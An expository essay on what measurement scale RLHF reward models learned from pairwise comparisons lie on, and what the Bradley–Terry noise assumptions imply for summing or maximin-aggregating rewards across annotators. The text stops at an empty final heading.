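# What scale learned rewards are measured on, and what combining them across people presupposes

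## What is a reward model, and what is a measurement scale?

A reward model is a function, fitted to human judgements, that assigns a number to each response to a prompt. Developers of language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to favour the answers that people prefer. The people who provide these judgements are called annotators, and they often disagree. A developer who wants one model to serve all of them has to combine their preferences, for instance by adding up everyone's rewards or by giving priority to whoever has the lowest. Both methods treat different people's rewards as comparable. Whether that makes sense depends on the kind of scale the rewards are measured on. Researchers in measurement theory and welfare economics studied this question long before anyone trained a language model.

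### Training on comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a standard three-step recipe for RLHF, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers now combine it with other kinds of training, such as practice on problems whose answers a program can check, but RLHF is still the dominant method for training on people's preferences.

The developer first takes a model that only continues text and trains it further on examples of good answers, so that it answers questions. The developer then samples two or more responses to each of many prompts and shows them to annotators, who pick the better one. The response they pick need not be correct or even good, only better than the alternatives shown.

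Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of scores: an evaluator cannot put a meaningful score on a paragraph of text, but can reliably tell which of two paragraphs is better. Some interfaces also let annotators grade the strength of a preference. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, with a strong preference for one response at each end. Even there, Lambert notes, the developers kept only the direction of the preference when they trained the reward model. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception, with a training formula that took the size of the stated difference into account. In the usual case, the size of a reward difference has to come from the pattern of choices, because training discards any strength ratings the annotators gave.

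The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The developer adjusts it until responses annotators chose tend to score higher than responses they rejected.

In the last step the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. At this point it helps to see the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The model as it stood before preference training is the reference policy, and a penalty keeps the new policy from straying too far from it. Without the penalty, training would find and exploit the reward model's mistakes. Writing π for the new policy, π_ref for the reference policy, r for the reward and λ for the weight of the penalty, the developer maximises

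average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y a response drawn from π, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new policy has a simple form: π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ). Take two responses that were equally probable at the start, and let one have a reward 2 higher than the other. With λ = 1 it ends up e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. With λ = 0.5 the factor is about 55.

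So the sizes of the rewards matter under the penalised objective, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. When the penalty is weak, even a small gap between the rewards of two responses can shift a large amount of probability, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, by contrast, doesn't change the policy, because the probabilities have to sum to one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, because the aim is to identify good ones. That is true for someone who samples several responses and keeps the top scorer, but not for someone who trains a policy on the penalised objective.

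Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The fitted policy still defines a reward implicitly. One can calculate it, up to a constant for each prompt, from how much more probable a response is under the fitted policy than under the reference policy. Rawat therefore treats the problem of combining different people's preferences as common to both methods.

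### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly always they use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has long served to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, the model sets the probability that an annotator chooses y at

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

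The log-odds of choosing y over y′ equal the difference between their rewards. If an annotator sees the same pair many times and picks y in 88% of cases, the odds are 88 to 12, or about 7.3 to 1. The natural logarithm of 7.3 is 1.99, so the reward of y is about 2 points higher than that of y′. An even split corresponds to a difference of 0, a 73% preference to a difference of 1, and a 95% preference to a difference of about 3. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by e, roughly 2.7.

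The developer fits the reward model by minimising a penalty summed over all the comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model scores y above y′ by 2, the penalty is 0.13 when the annotator picks y and 2.13 when the annotator picks y′. If annotators pick y 88 times and y′ 12 times, the total is smallest at a difference of 1.99, where the model gives y about an 88% chance of being picked. More generally, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that minimising this penalty amounts to bringing the model's predicted win probabilities as close as possible to the frequencies in the data.

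Nobody collects a hundred judgements on each pair, though. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling, where a given response typically appears in only one comparison, with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. A reward model has to predict from features of the text, using what it learned from similar prompts and responses, so an "88%" is a prediction that nobody has checked against repeated choices on that pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, which does not imply that human values are single numbers.

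There is a second way to read the formula, which economists know as a random-utility model. Let u_i(y) be the underlying utility that person i attaches to response y. Each time the person judges a pair, a random error adds itself to each utility, and the person chooses the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve) with spread s_i, the probability of choosing y over y′ comes out as

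P_i(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i(y) − u_i(y′)) / s_i)),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with r_i = u_i / s_i. Normally distributed errors lead instead to the older Thurstone model, whose curve has a similar shape. The quantity s_i is the person's noise scale. Someone with a small noise scale chooses very consistently, and someone with a large one often picks the response with the lower utility. Choices reveal only the quotient r_i, and that is the learned reward.

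In the derivation that Sun and colleagues call canonical, each annotator's choice is fixed, and the randomness comes from drawing an annotator out of a population whose members have different biases. They add that randomness on each occasion of judging can give the same formula. The source of randomness changes what a figure of 88% means, since it could describe one person who wavers or a crowd in which 12 people out of 100 firmly disagree with the rest. Standard practice doesn't separate these interpretations, because it treats annotators as interchangeable and, according to Halpern and colleagues, treats their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. The symbols u_i and s_i belong to the interpretation in which individuals waver, and each person has their own utility and noise scale.

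### Kinds of scale

A measurement scale assigns numbers to things so that relations among the numbers mirror relations among the things. Usually more than one set of numbers will do this. For example, a length can be given in inches or in centimetres, and neither is more correct. The psychologist S. S. Stevens concluded that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same whichever legitimate set of numbers they pick, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) recounts. An admissible transformation converts one legitimate set into another, and so preserves everything the data establish. Stevens classified scales by their admissible transformations. The numbers on a scale are more informative when it has fewer of these transformations.

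The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is a standard example of an ordinal scale. A mineral that scratches another gets the higher number. Any renumbering that keeps the order would work as well, so a gap of 3 between two minerals doesn't show that they differ more in hardness than two minerals with a gap of 1.

Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, which means that both the zero and the size of a degree are conventions. If one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit, but ratios of the temperatures themselves depend on the scale. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* gives the example of a meteorologist who compares a day at 90°F with a day at 45°F. The first reading is twice the second in Fahrenheit, but in Celsius the readings are 32.2 and 7.2, a ratio of about 4.5.

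Length is measured on a ratio scale, which has a natural zero and a unit chosen by convention. A plank twice as long as another in inches is therefore also twice as long in centimetres. Temperature in kelvin works the same way.

Another relevant type of scale has a fixed unit and a free zero. If two surveyors measure heights in centimetres, one from the floor and the other from a tabletop, they will agree that one shelf is 20 centimetres above another but disagree about how high either shelf is. Celsius and kelvin are related in the same way, since the degree is the same size in both and the readings differ by a constant 273.15.

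| Scale | Example | Admissible transformation of x | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Mohs hardness | any increasing function | order |
| Interval | Celsius and Fahrenheit | a + bx, with b > 0 | ratios of differences |
| Fixed unit, free zero | height in centimetres above an arbitrary mark | a + x | differences |
| Ratio | length | bx, with b > 0 | ratios |

The type of scale depends more on the measuring procedure than on the thing measured. Temperature can be measured on two types of scale, and so can hardness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention methods other than the scratch test, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, that put hardness on a ratio scale. The meaning of a number for someone's preference likewise depends on how the developer obtained it. If the numbers come from pairwise choices, the zero point is certainly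 arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choice probability, while the unit depends on an assumption about noise.

### Adding rewards, or raising the lowest

All of these examples concern one set of numbers, but preference training involves many people. Halpern and colleagues point out that when annotators genuinely disagree, fitting a single reward goes beyond estimation and determines whose preferences take priority.

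Two rules for settling this have a long history in ethics and economics. The utilitarian rule is to add up everyone's rewards and choose the policy with the largest sum. The maximin rule is to choose the policy whose worst-off person or group has the highest reward. Rawat calls MaxMin-RLHF, a training method built on maximin, explicitly egalitarian.

Take the simplest case, with two people and a policy that can give one of two responses, X or Y.

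| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's reward | 5 | 2 |
| Ben's reward | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 4 |
| Lowest | 0 | 2 |

Moving from X to Y, Ana loses 3 and Ben gains only 2, so X has the higher sum. Y is better under maximin because nobody falls below 2 in Y.

If we add 4 to both of Ben's rewards, he has 4 under X and 6 under Y. The gap between them is still 2, so the Bradley–Terry model still predicts that he picks Y about 88% of the time, and Ana's choices don't change either. The sum still favours X, by 9 to 8. But maximin switches from Y to X, because the lowest reward under X is now Ben's 4, while the lowest under Y is Ana's 2.

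If we instead double Ben's rewards in the first table, to 0 and 4, the higher total switches to Y, 6 to 5. A Ben who cared twice as much and had twice the noise in his choices would choose exactly as the original Ben does.

The two rules are vulnerable in different places because they use different comparisons. To find the larger sum one needs only each person's gain or loss in moving from one option to the other, and a personal zero drops out of that subtraction. What the sum does need is a common unit: Ana's loss of 3 outweighs Ben's gain of 2 only if her points and his measure the same thing. Maximin has to establish who is worse off, which means comparing Ben's level under X with Ana's level under Y. For that the two zeros must line up as well. (A change in one person's unit can upset maximin too, since it moves levels along with differences.)

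A developer who fits one reward model to Ana's choices and another to Ben's gets two columns of numbers that look like the ones in the table. Do those numbers support comparing Ana's loss with Ben's gain, or her level with his?

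## What do pairwise comparisons determine about one person's reward?

Before comparing Ana's rewards with Ben's, we need to know how much Ana's choices determine about her own rewards. Suppose Ana has judged every pair of responses to every prompt so many times that we know her choice probabilities exactly. No real annotator does this, but anything these probabilities leave undetermined will stay undetermined however many comparisons a developer collects.

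### The zero

Adding 4 to both of Ben's rewards changed none of his choice probabilities. The amount added can also differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. We can replace Ana's reward r_i(x, y) for response y to prompt x with r_i(x, y) + a_i(x), where a_i(x) is any number chosen for that prompt, without changing any difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. Ana's reward therefore has a separate arbitrary zero for every prompt. Suppose her reward model scores two answers to a medical question at 5 and 3, and two poems at 1 and −1. Adding 100 to both poems' scores changes none of the predictions, so the original scores are not evidence that Ana likes the better medical answer more than the better poem, or that she likes either of them at all. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) concludes that this makes it hard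 for developers to set a trustworthy threshold for a good enough response.

A trained reward model does output one particular number for each response, but the zero of its scale comes from the starting weights and from features that different prompts share. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code. A developer could collect such comparisons directly, and Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in restricting annotators to responses that share a prompt. With enough comparisons to link all the prompts, the separate shifts for each prompt would have to be equal, and only a single arbitrary constant would remain. Annotators would need to know what they were judging, though, because it is unclear what it means to prefer a sonnet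 to a sorting function.

Direct preference optimisation has the same freedom. If we take the formula for the optimal policy and solve it for the reward, we get

r(x, y) = λ · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ · log Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in every comparison and never has to be calculated. The usual implicit reward leaves it out, which amounts to choosing a zero: a response that is as probable after training as before gets an implicit reward of 0. That zero depends on the reference policy and on what training did to the other responses, and it doesn't mark a point at which Ana is indifferent to what she gets.

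### The unit

Ana's choices depend only on the utility gap divided by her noise scale, so multiplying all her utilities and her noise scale by the same positive number b_i doesn't change her behaviour. She picks the better response 88% of the time with a gap of 2 and a noise scale of 1, and also with a gap of 10 and a noise scale of 5, so we couldn't distinguish the two cases by collecting more judgements from her.

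Most software hides this by leaving the noise scale out of the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Sun and colleagues describe this constant as absorbed into the utilities. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the zero and the unit are just as arbitrary with normally distributed errors. They observe that Bradley–Terry rewards have a definite unit only because the model fixes the noise distribution in advance.

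The convention becomes visible when researchers try to estimate noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a separate noise scale for each prompt and has to require that the scales' geometric mean over the training prompts equal one. Otherwise, doubling all the scales and all the rewards would fit the data just as well. (The method also confines each scale to between ½ and 2.) In theoretical work, a bound in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) for training on a limited number of noisy comparisons likewise depends on a ratio, the noise scale divided by the spread of the true rewards.

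Ana's learned reward and her underlying utility are therefore on different types of scale. Her learned reward r_i has a fixed unit and a free zero for each prompt. Her utility u_i equals s_i · r_i plus a constant, with s_i unknown, so its unit is also free and it is on an interval scale. With several annotators, the usual set-up gives everyone the same noise scale, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) does. This is an assumption about people that no single person's choices can test.

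### The shape of the error

So far the errors have followed a known distribution. Halpern and colleagues treat that distribution as a modelling choice, and the usual one owes a good deal to mathematical convenience. Sun and colleagues consider a normal distribution for the difference between two errors as a natural alternative. The two assumptions translate the same choice probabilities into different rewards:

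| Probability of choosing y | Reward difference, Bradley–Terry | Reward difference, standard normal |
|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1 | 0.62 |
| 88.1% | 2 | 1.18 |
| 95.3% | 3 | 1.67 |
| 99.3% | 5 | 2.47 |

No change of unit turns one column into the other, because the largest difference is five times the smallest under Bradley–Terry and about four times the smallest under the normal distribution.

In principle, a developer can use Ana's choices to tell the two models apart. If she picks A over B 73.1% of the time and B over C equally often, Bradley–Terry predicts she'll pick A over C 88.1% of the time, and the normal model predicts 89.1%. To detect that one-percentage-point gap with any confidence, the developer would need about 4,000 judgements of A against C from Ana alone, and would have to measure the other two pairs just as precisely.

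*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) allows any error distribution, as long as it is the same for all pairs. A bigger reward difference still means a higher choice probability, but we no longer know how much higher. Choices then reveal the order of the differences. Suppose Ana picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70%, and A over C 90%. Then the reward difference between A and B is larger than the one between B and C. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 fit these figures, and so do rewards of 10, 1 and 0, each with its own error distribution.

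More responses narrow this down. Suppose Ana picks a response D over B 70% of the time, and A over D 70% of the time. Equal probabilities mean equal differences, so the steps from C to B, from B to D and from D to A are all the same size, and A is exactly twice as far above B as B is above C. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit these comparisons, but 10, 1 and 0 don't. The size of each step remains unknown. Kallus proves a general version of this result. If the comparisons are rich enough to supply small steps everywhere, the order of the differences fixes the reward up to one overall unit and a shift for each prompt. Determining ratios of differences within Ana's column therefore requires a common error distribution and a great many comparisons, but not the Bradley–Terry formula.

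One can also ask people directly which differences are larger, or infer this from something other than their choices. Kaufmann and colleagues rank an annotator's comparisons by how strong each preference seems, using signs such as a fast response. They cite a result that such rankings determine utility up to a linear transformation under reasonable assumptions.

Measuring Ana's reward on an interval scale depends on assuming that errors have the same distribution for every pair, which isn't obviously true. If two copies of an essay differ only by a spelling mistake in the title, Ana may pick the clean copy 95% of the time even though she barely cares. Two essays with different arguments, tones and lengths are much harder to compare, so she may pick her favourite only 65% of the time even though she cares a great deal. If noise can vary from pair to pair, a 95% preference could come from a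 large difference in reward with ordinary noise or a tiny difference with very little noise. Any set of rewards that puts the responses in the right order can then reproduce Ana's choice probabilities exactly, given a suitable noise scale for each pair. Her choices therefore determine only the order of the responses, which makes her reward ordinal rather than interval.

Some choice patterns rule out common noise. Suppose Ana picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each 73% of the time. With common noise, equal probabilities imply equal reward differences, but the difference between A and C has to be the sum of the other two, so no single error distribution fits. A developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry model and get reward estimates. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the fit then weights each pair according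 to how often it appears in the data.

The weights matter for Ana's three responses. If the data include no comparisons of A with C, the fitted difference between A and C is 2. It falls to 1.37 if all three pairs appear equally often, and to 1.05 if A and C are compared ten times as often as each of the other pairs. Ana's preferences are the same in all three cases, and only the developer's sampling of pairs differs.

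### A person who never wavers

Now suppose Ana picks y over y′ every time. The Bradley–Terry penalty for each choice, log(1 + e^(−d)) for a fitted difference of d, falls from 0.13 at d = 2 to 0.007 at d = 5 and 0.00005 at d = 10. A larger difference always fits slightly better, so there is no best value, and a developer who simply kept minimising the penalty would push d towards infinity.

Developers avoid this by adding a second penalty on large rewards (regularisation) or by stopping the training early. Either way, they end up choosing the size of the reward. Suppose Ana picked y in all 100 comparisons, and the developer adds ρ · d²/2 to the total penalty. The best difference d is then 3.4 with ρ = 1, 5.2 with ρ = 0.1 and 7.2 with ρ = 0.01. A reader who saw only the fitted rewards might conclude that Ana cares twice as much in the third case as in the first, although her choices were the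 same.

This is more common than it sounds. Kaufmann and colleagues recall the classical result that finite estimates require the graph of comparisons to be strongly connected. This means that however the responses are split into two groups, each group must win at least once against the other. Preference datasets fall far short of this condition, because a typical response appears in only one comparison, which it either wins or loses. If a developer gave each response its own free parameter, nearly every estimated difference would diverge to infinity.

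Real reward models produce moderate numbers because they can't treat each response separately. A neural network gives similar texts similar scores, so if annotators prefer the longer answer in some comparisons and the shorter one in others, its scores have to be a compromise. To check how well fitted rewards recover the sizes of differences in utility, Kaufmann and colleagues simulated choices from known utilities and correlated the true and fitted distances, using a measure that doesn't depend on the zero or the unit. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models did clearly better than chance across their synthetic datasets. But a version that also learned from simulated response times matched the ordinary model's results with 61–83% of the data, so the choices alone left out some of the information about size. Nobody can run this check properly on real annotators, because their true utilities are unknown.

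Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward to constrain, but its implicit reward difference can also grow without limit. That difference is λ times the change in the log-odds of the two responses from the reference policy. For any positive λ, it can grow without limit only if training makes the rejected response ever less probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a variant called IPO that prevents this by giving the difference a finite target, which the developer again chooses.

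### What policy training does with the freedom

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the developer does with the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a precise test. The ambiguity is harmless for an application if every reward function that would produce the same data leads to the same result in that application.

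Shifting the rewards doesn't change the policy, because Z(x) absorbs the shift, but changing their unit does. Suppose y and y′ are the only two responses, equally probable under the reference policy, and λ = 1. If Ana's reward for y is 2 higher than her reward for y′, the policy produces y 88% of the time. Multiplying her rewards by 5 raises this to 99.995%. It also raises the divergence from the reference policy from 0.33 to 0.69, which is practically the maximum for two equally likely responses. If we don't know her noise scale, her choices are compatible with both sets of rewards. And if she always chooses the same response, ordinary decisions about regularisation can produce a change of this size.

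If a developer is training a policy for Ana alone, the scale of her rewards isn't a problem, because multiplying both her rewards and λ by 5 leaves the policy unchanged, and developers have to tune λ anyway. Kallus points out that the policy depends on the scale of the reward when λ is fixed, but not when the developer fixes a budget for the average divergence from the reference policy and maximises reward within it. Under a budget, multiplying all rewards by 5 multiplies the value of every permitted policy by 5, so the best policy stays the same.

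This works only if the same factor applies to every prompt. Suppose two prompts each have two equally probable responses with a reward difference of 2. If the average divergence is limited to 0.33, the policy produces the better response 88% of the time on both. Multiplying the second prompt's rewards by 5 under the same limit shifts most of the divergence to that prompt. The policy then produces the better response 98% of the time on the second prompt and only 68% on the first. This can happen without any change in Ana's preferences, since she may just find the second prompt's responses easier to tell apart.

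Tuning λ also cannot correct errors in the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. Suppose three responses start out equally probable and have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Whatever the value of λ, the top response becomes more probable than the middle one by the same factor as the middle one becomes more probable than the bottom one. If the rewards are 10, 1 and 0, the two factors differ at every λ.

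### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Researchers met most of these problems earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what someone does over a sequence of steps. Just as the zero point of the reward can be chosen freely for each prompt, a "potential" can be chosen freely for each state of the world. If a robot gains 10 points for entering the kitchen and loses 10 for leaving, the two cancel, ignoring any discount on later rewards, and no route becomes more attractive than it was. Skalse and colleagues define this operation, potential shaping, as adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount applied to each later step. Over an endless sequence, all the added terms cancel except the one for the starting state. It was already well known that potential shaping never changes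 which policies are optimal.

The unit is confounded with noise here as well. One common model of imperfect behaviour makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β · A), where A is the action's advantage over the best available action and β is the inverse temperature, the counterpart of 1 / s_i. Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that the ambiguity is much greater if we don't know how the person turns preferences into actions. A person who perfectly maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one who perfectly minimizes the opposite reward. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, since some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. Comparisons have the same ambiguity if we allow for annotators who tend to choose the worse response. *Trust, Don't Trust,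 or Flip* (2026) fits one reward along with a trust weight for each annotator, which is negative for such people. Fixing the largest absolute weight at 1 sets the reward's unit, but reversing the sign of every reward and every weight together still leaves all predicted choices unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model excludes this by requiring s_i to be positive, which amounts to assuming that Ana usually picks the response she likes better.

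## What kind of comparison between people do learned rewards allow?

Suppose Ana's noise is the same for every pair of responses. Her choices then fix her utilities except for their zero and unit, and Ben's choices do the same for his. We still don't know whether we can change Ana's unit without also changing Ben's. Economists who study collective decisions classify utilities by whether such changes can be made separately, and where learned rewards fall in this classification depends on what the developer assumes about noise.

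### Classes of comparability

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine people's rankings of some options into one ranking for the group. As Bossert and Weymark (2004) recount in *Utility in Social Choice*, the only rules that satisfy his conditions are dictatorial, meaning that the group's ranking always follows the same person's strict preferences, whatever others prefer. In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed giving the rule numerical utilities instead of rankings, along with an account of which comparisons among the numbers are meaningful. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, credit Sen and several others with turning this into a formal requirement over the next decade. The rule must rank the options the same way before and after any change to everyone's utilities that preserves the meaningful comparisons. The set of all such changes is called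 the invariance class.

The classes below follow d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*. Here φ is any increasing function, a is any number and b is any positive number. A subscript i means that the function or number can differ from person to person.

| Class | Permitted change to u_i | What we can compare between people | Rules that survive |
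|---|---|---|---|
| Independent monotone | φ_i(u_i) | nothing | dictatorship |
| Independent affine | a_i + b_i u_i | nothing | dictatorship |
| Unit comparable | a_i + b u_i | gains and losses | sum, weighted sums |
| Level comparable | φ(u_i) | levels | maximin |
| Fully comparable | a + b u_i | levels, gains and losses | sum, maximin, sums with extra weight for the worse off |
| Independent ratio | b_i u_i | position relative to a shared zero | product of positive utilities |

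The last column gives the best-known rules that rank two options using only people's utilities for those two. More rules can be used when fewer changes are permitted, because the numbers then contain more usable information.

The earlier example shows why the sum fails when only levels are comparable. Ana and Ben had 5 and 0 under X, and 2 and 2 under Y. Taking the square root of all four numbers keeps them in the same order, so maximin still picks Y. But the totals for X and Y change from 5 and 4 to 2.24 and 2.83, so the sum now picks Y instead of X.

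With independent ratio scales, multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 multiplies the product of Ana's and Ben's utilities by 10 under every option, so the ranking stays the same. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that these scales still involve a comparison between people, because nobody's zero can move. The zero could be each person's worst conceivable outcome, for example.

Independent affine utilities are no more useful than rankings for combining preferences across people, even though, unlike rankings, they show how strongly Ana prefers X to Y compared with how strongly she prefers Y to Z. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a rule that respects unanimous preferences and is unaffected by independent shifts of each person's zero must favour whichever option has the larger weighted sum, for some fixed set of weights. Suppose Ana and Ben both have positive weights, and X beats Y because Ana's weighted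 gain exceeds Ben's weighted loss. If we multiply Ben's utilities by a large enough number, his loss becomes larger than her gain and Y wins. But with independent affine utilities, changing Ben's unit isn't supposed to affect the result. So one of the weights has to be zero, which makes the other person a dictator.

A rule can avoid this result if it also uses utilities for options other than the two it is ranking. For example, John Nash's solution to bargaining problems measures each person's gain relative to the outcome if no agreement is reached, and selects the agreement with the largest product of gains. Changing anyone's zero or unit doesn't affect which agreement it selects. D'Aspremont and Gevers accept that one can construct comparisons between people in this general way, as a by-product of a voting procedure, but doubt that the resulting ranking is adequate for judging what is better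 for society.

### Where learned rewards belong

Person i's utility u_i equals s_i · r_i plus a constant. The constant is always free, so everything turns on the noise scale s_i.

| Assumption about noise | Class of the utilities | Is the sum meaningful? | Is maximin meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may differ from pair to pair | independent monotone | no | no |
| Each person has one noise scale, of unknown size | independent affine | no | no |
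| Everyone has the same noise scale | unit comparable | yes | no |
| Everyone has the same noise scale, and some response has the same value for all | fully comparable | yes | yes |

The choices could be identical in all four rows, so a dataset of comparisons has an invariance class only once someone adds an assumption about noise. Two people's noise scales don't have to be equal for their rewards to be put in the same unit. If a developer somehow knew that Ben's noise scale was twice Ana's, they could do this by doubling Ben's rewards.

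The learned rewards look more precise than the utilities because their unit is fixed. The only change still allowed is adding a separate constant a_i to each person's reward r_i. D'Aspremont and Gevers remark that when nobody's unit can change, the natural interpretation is that the unit is comparable between people. That inference is risky here. Ana's and Ben's units are fixed only because the software sets both noise scales to 1, and nobody measured either scale.

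Each person's reward also has a separate arbitrary zero for every prompt, but this adds no further problem when the options are whole policies. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and we add 100 to all of Ana's rewards on the second. Her average reward rises by 50 under every policy, so the change only shifts her overall zero.

Developers often fit one reward model per group instead of one per person. Comparing differences in average utility across groups then requires a further assumption, that disagreement within groups distorts every group's rewards in the same proportion. Suppose everyone in two groups has a noise scale of 1. In the united group, every member's utility for y is 2 higher than for y′. In the divided group, half the members have a difference of 4 and half are indifferent, so the average is also 2. Members of the united group pick y 88% of the time, and the fitted reward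 difference is 2. In the divided group, the two halves pick y 98% and 50% of the time, or 74% overall, and the fitted difference is only 1.05. The divided group therefore appears to gain about half as much from y, although the average gain is the same in both groups. No single rescaling of a group's rewards can correct this, because its members may agree about one pair and disagree about another. Without the further assumption, group rewards belong at best to the independent affine class as measures of average utility.

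### How the assumption enters in practice

Researchers who combine rewards usually build the noise assumption into their model. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) aims to find the responses with the highest average utility in a population. Its model assumes that every user's choices contain Gumbel errors with a spread of exactly 1, and that an "outside option" is worth 0 to every user. The shared spread makes units comparable across users, and the shared option makes levels comparable. Finding the highest average requires only the shared spread, so the target is well defined within the model, but the model provides no evidence that real users are equally noisy.

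Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, adapt a voting criterion that Condorcet proposed in the eighteenth century, under which an option that would beat every other option in a majority vote should win. In their version, if the average voter's reward for one response exceeds their reward for another by more than some margin, the group's score must do so too. The average can disagree with the majority, although they present it as capturing the same idea. If two voters prefer one response by 1 point each and a third prefers the other by 5, the first response has majority support but a lower average reward. A developer needs only each person's ranking to hold a majority vote, but needs a common unit to average reward differences across people, and Dai and Fleisig's definition doesn't supply one.

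A common unit isn't enough for every rule, as a proposal by Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, illustrates. They fit a reward for each annotator, and assume that the same function converts reward differences into choice probabilities for everyone. They then combine the rewards of N annotators with the formula

(1/α) · log( (1/N) · Σ exp(α r_i) ).

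As α approaches 0 this becomes the plain average, and as α goes to minus infinity it becomes the lowest reward. Negative values in between give extra weight to people with low rewards. One property that Park and colleagues cite in the formula's favour is translation independence, which means that shifting the rewards doesn't alter the choice. This holds for every α if everyone's rewards shift by the same amount. Learned rewards, however, can shift by a different amount for each person, and only the plain average always gives the same choice after such shifts. With α = −1, the formula scores Y above X in Ana and Ben's example, by 2 to 0.7, but if we add 4 to both of Ben's rewards, it scores X above Y, by 4.4 to 2.7.

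Park and colleagues contrast their formula with a method by Zhong and colleagues from the same year, which satisfies scale independence instead. That method can multiply people's rewards together, so the result depends on where each person's zero is set but not on their unit. This suits independent ratio scales, but a reward learned from comparisons has an arbitrary zero. Zhong and colleagues also consider subtracting each person's lowest reward before multiplying. The result then depends on neither the zero nor the unit, but it does depend on which response each person likes least, even if nobody proposes using that response.

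### Why the sum follows from equal treatment

If we accept a common unit, there is a strong argument for ranking options by the plain sum of people's utilities. The argument assumes that the ranking rule meets three conditions. The ranking must stay the same when we shift one person's utilities by the same amount under every option. The rule must respect unanimity, so an option everyone prefers ranks higher. It must also be anonymous, so two options rank equally if they differ only in which person gets which utility.

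Suppose P and Q are any two options with the same total utility. P gives Ana p₁ and Ben p₂, and Q gives them q₁ and q₂, so p₁ + p₂ = q₁ + q₂. Adding q₂ − p₁ to Ana's utility under both options turns P into (q₂, p₂), writing Ana's utility first, and Q into (q₁ + q₂ − p₁, q₂), which equals (p₂, q₂) because the totals are the same. The two options now have the same utilities with the people swapped, so anonymity requires a tie. Since the shift wasn't allowed to affect the ranking, P and Q must have been tied to begin with.

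For example, X has utilities (5, 0), and another option, Z, has utilities (2, 3). Subtracting 2 from Ana's utility in each option gives (3, 0) and (0, 3). The rule has to treat these two pairs as equally good, so it has to treat X and Z as equally good too.

Unequal totals take one more step. To compare X with Y, whose utilities are (2, 2), introduce an option W with utilities (2.5, 2.5). X and W tie because both total 5. Everyone prefers W to Y, so W ranks above Y, and so does X. In general, whichever option has the larger total wins. (W doesn't have to be a real response, because the argument concerns rules that can rank any combination of utilities by the numbers alone.)

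Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, prove the result for any number of people, using an argument that goes back to John Milnor (1954). They list the utilities of each of the two options from highest to lowest, which anonymity permits, and then subtract the smaller number in each position from both. If the totals are equal, both lists become all zeros after at most as many rounds of these steps as there are people.

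Maximin is anonymous and respects unanimity, so the condition it violates is the one about shifts.

### What anonymity assumes about noise

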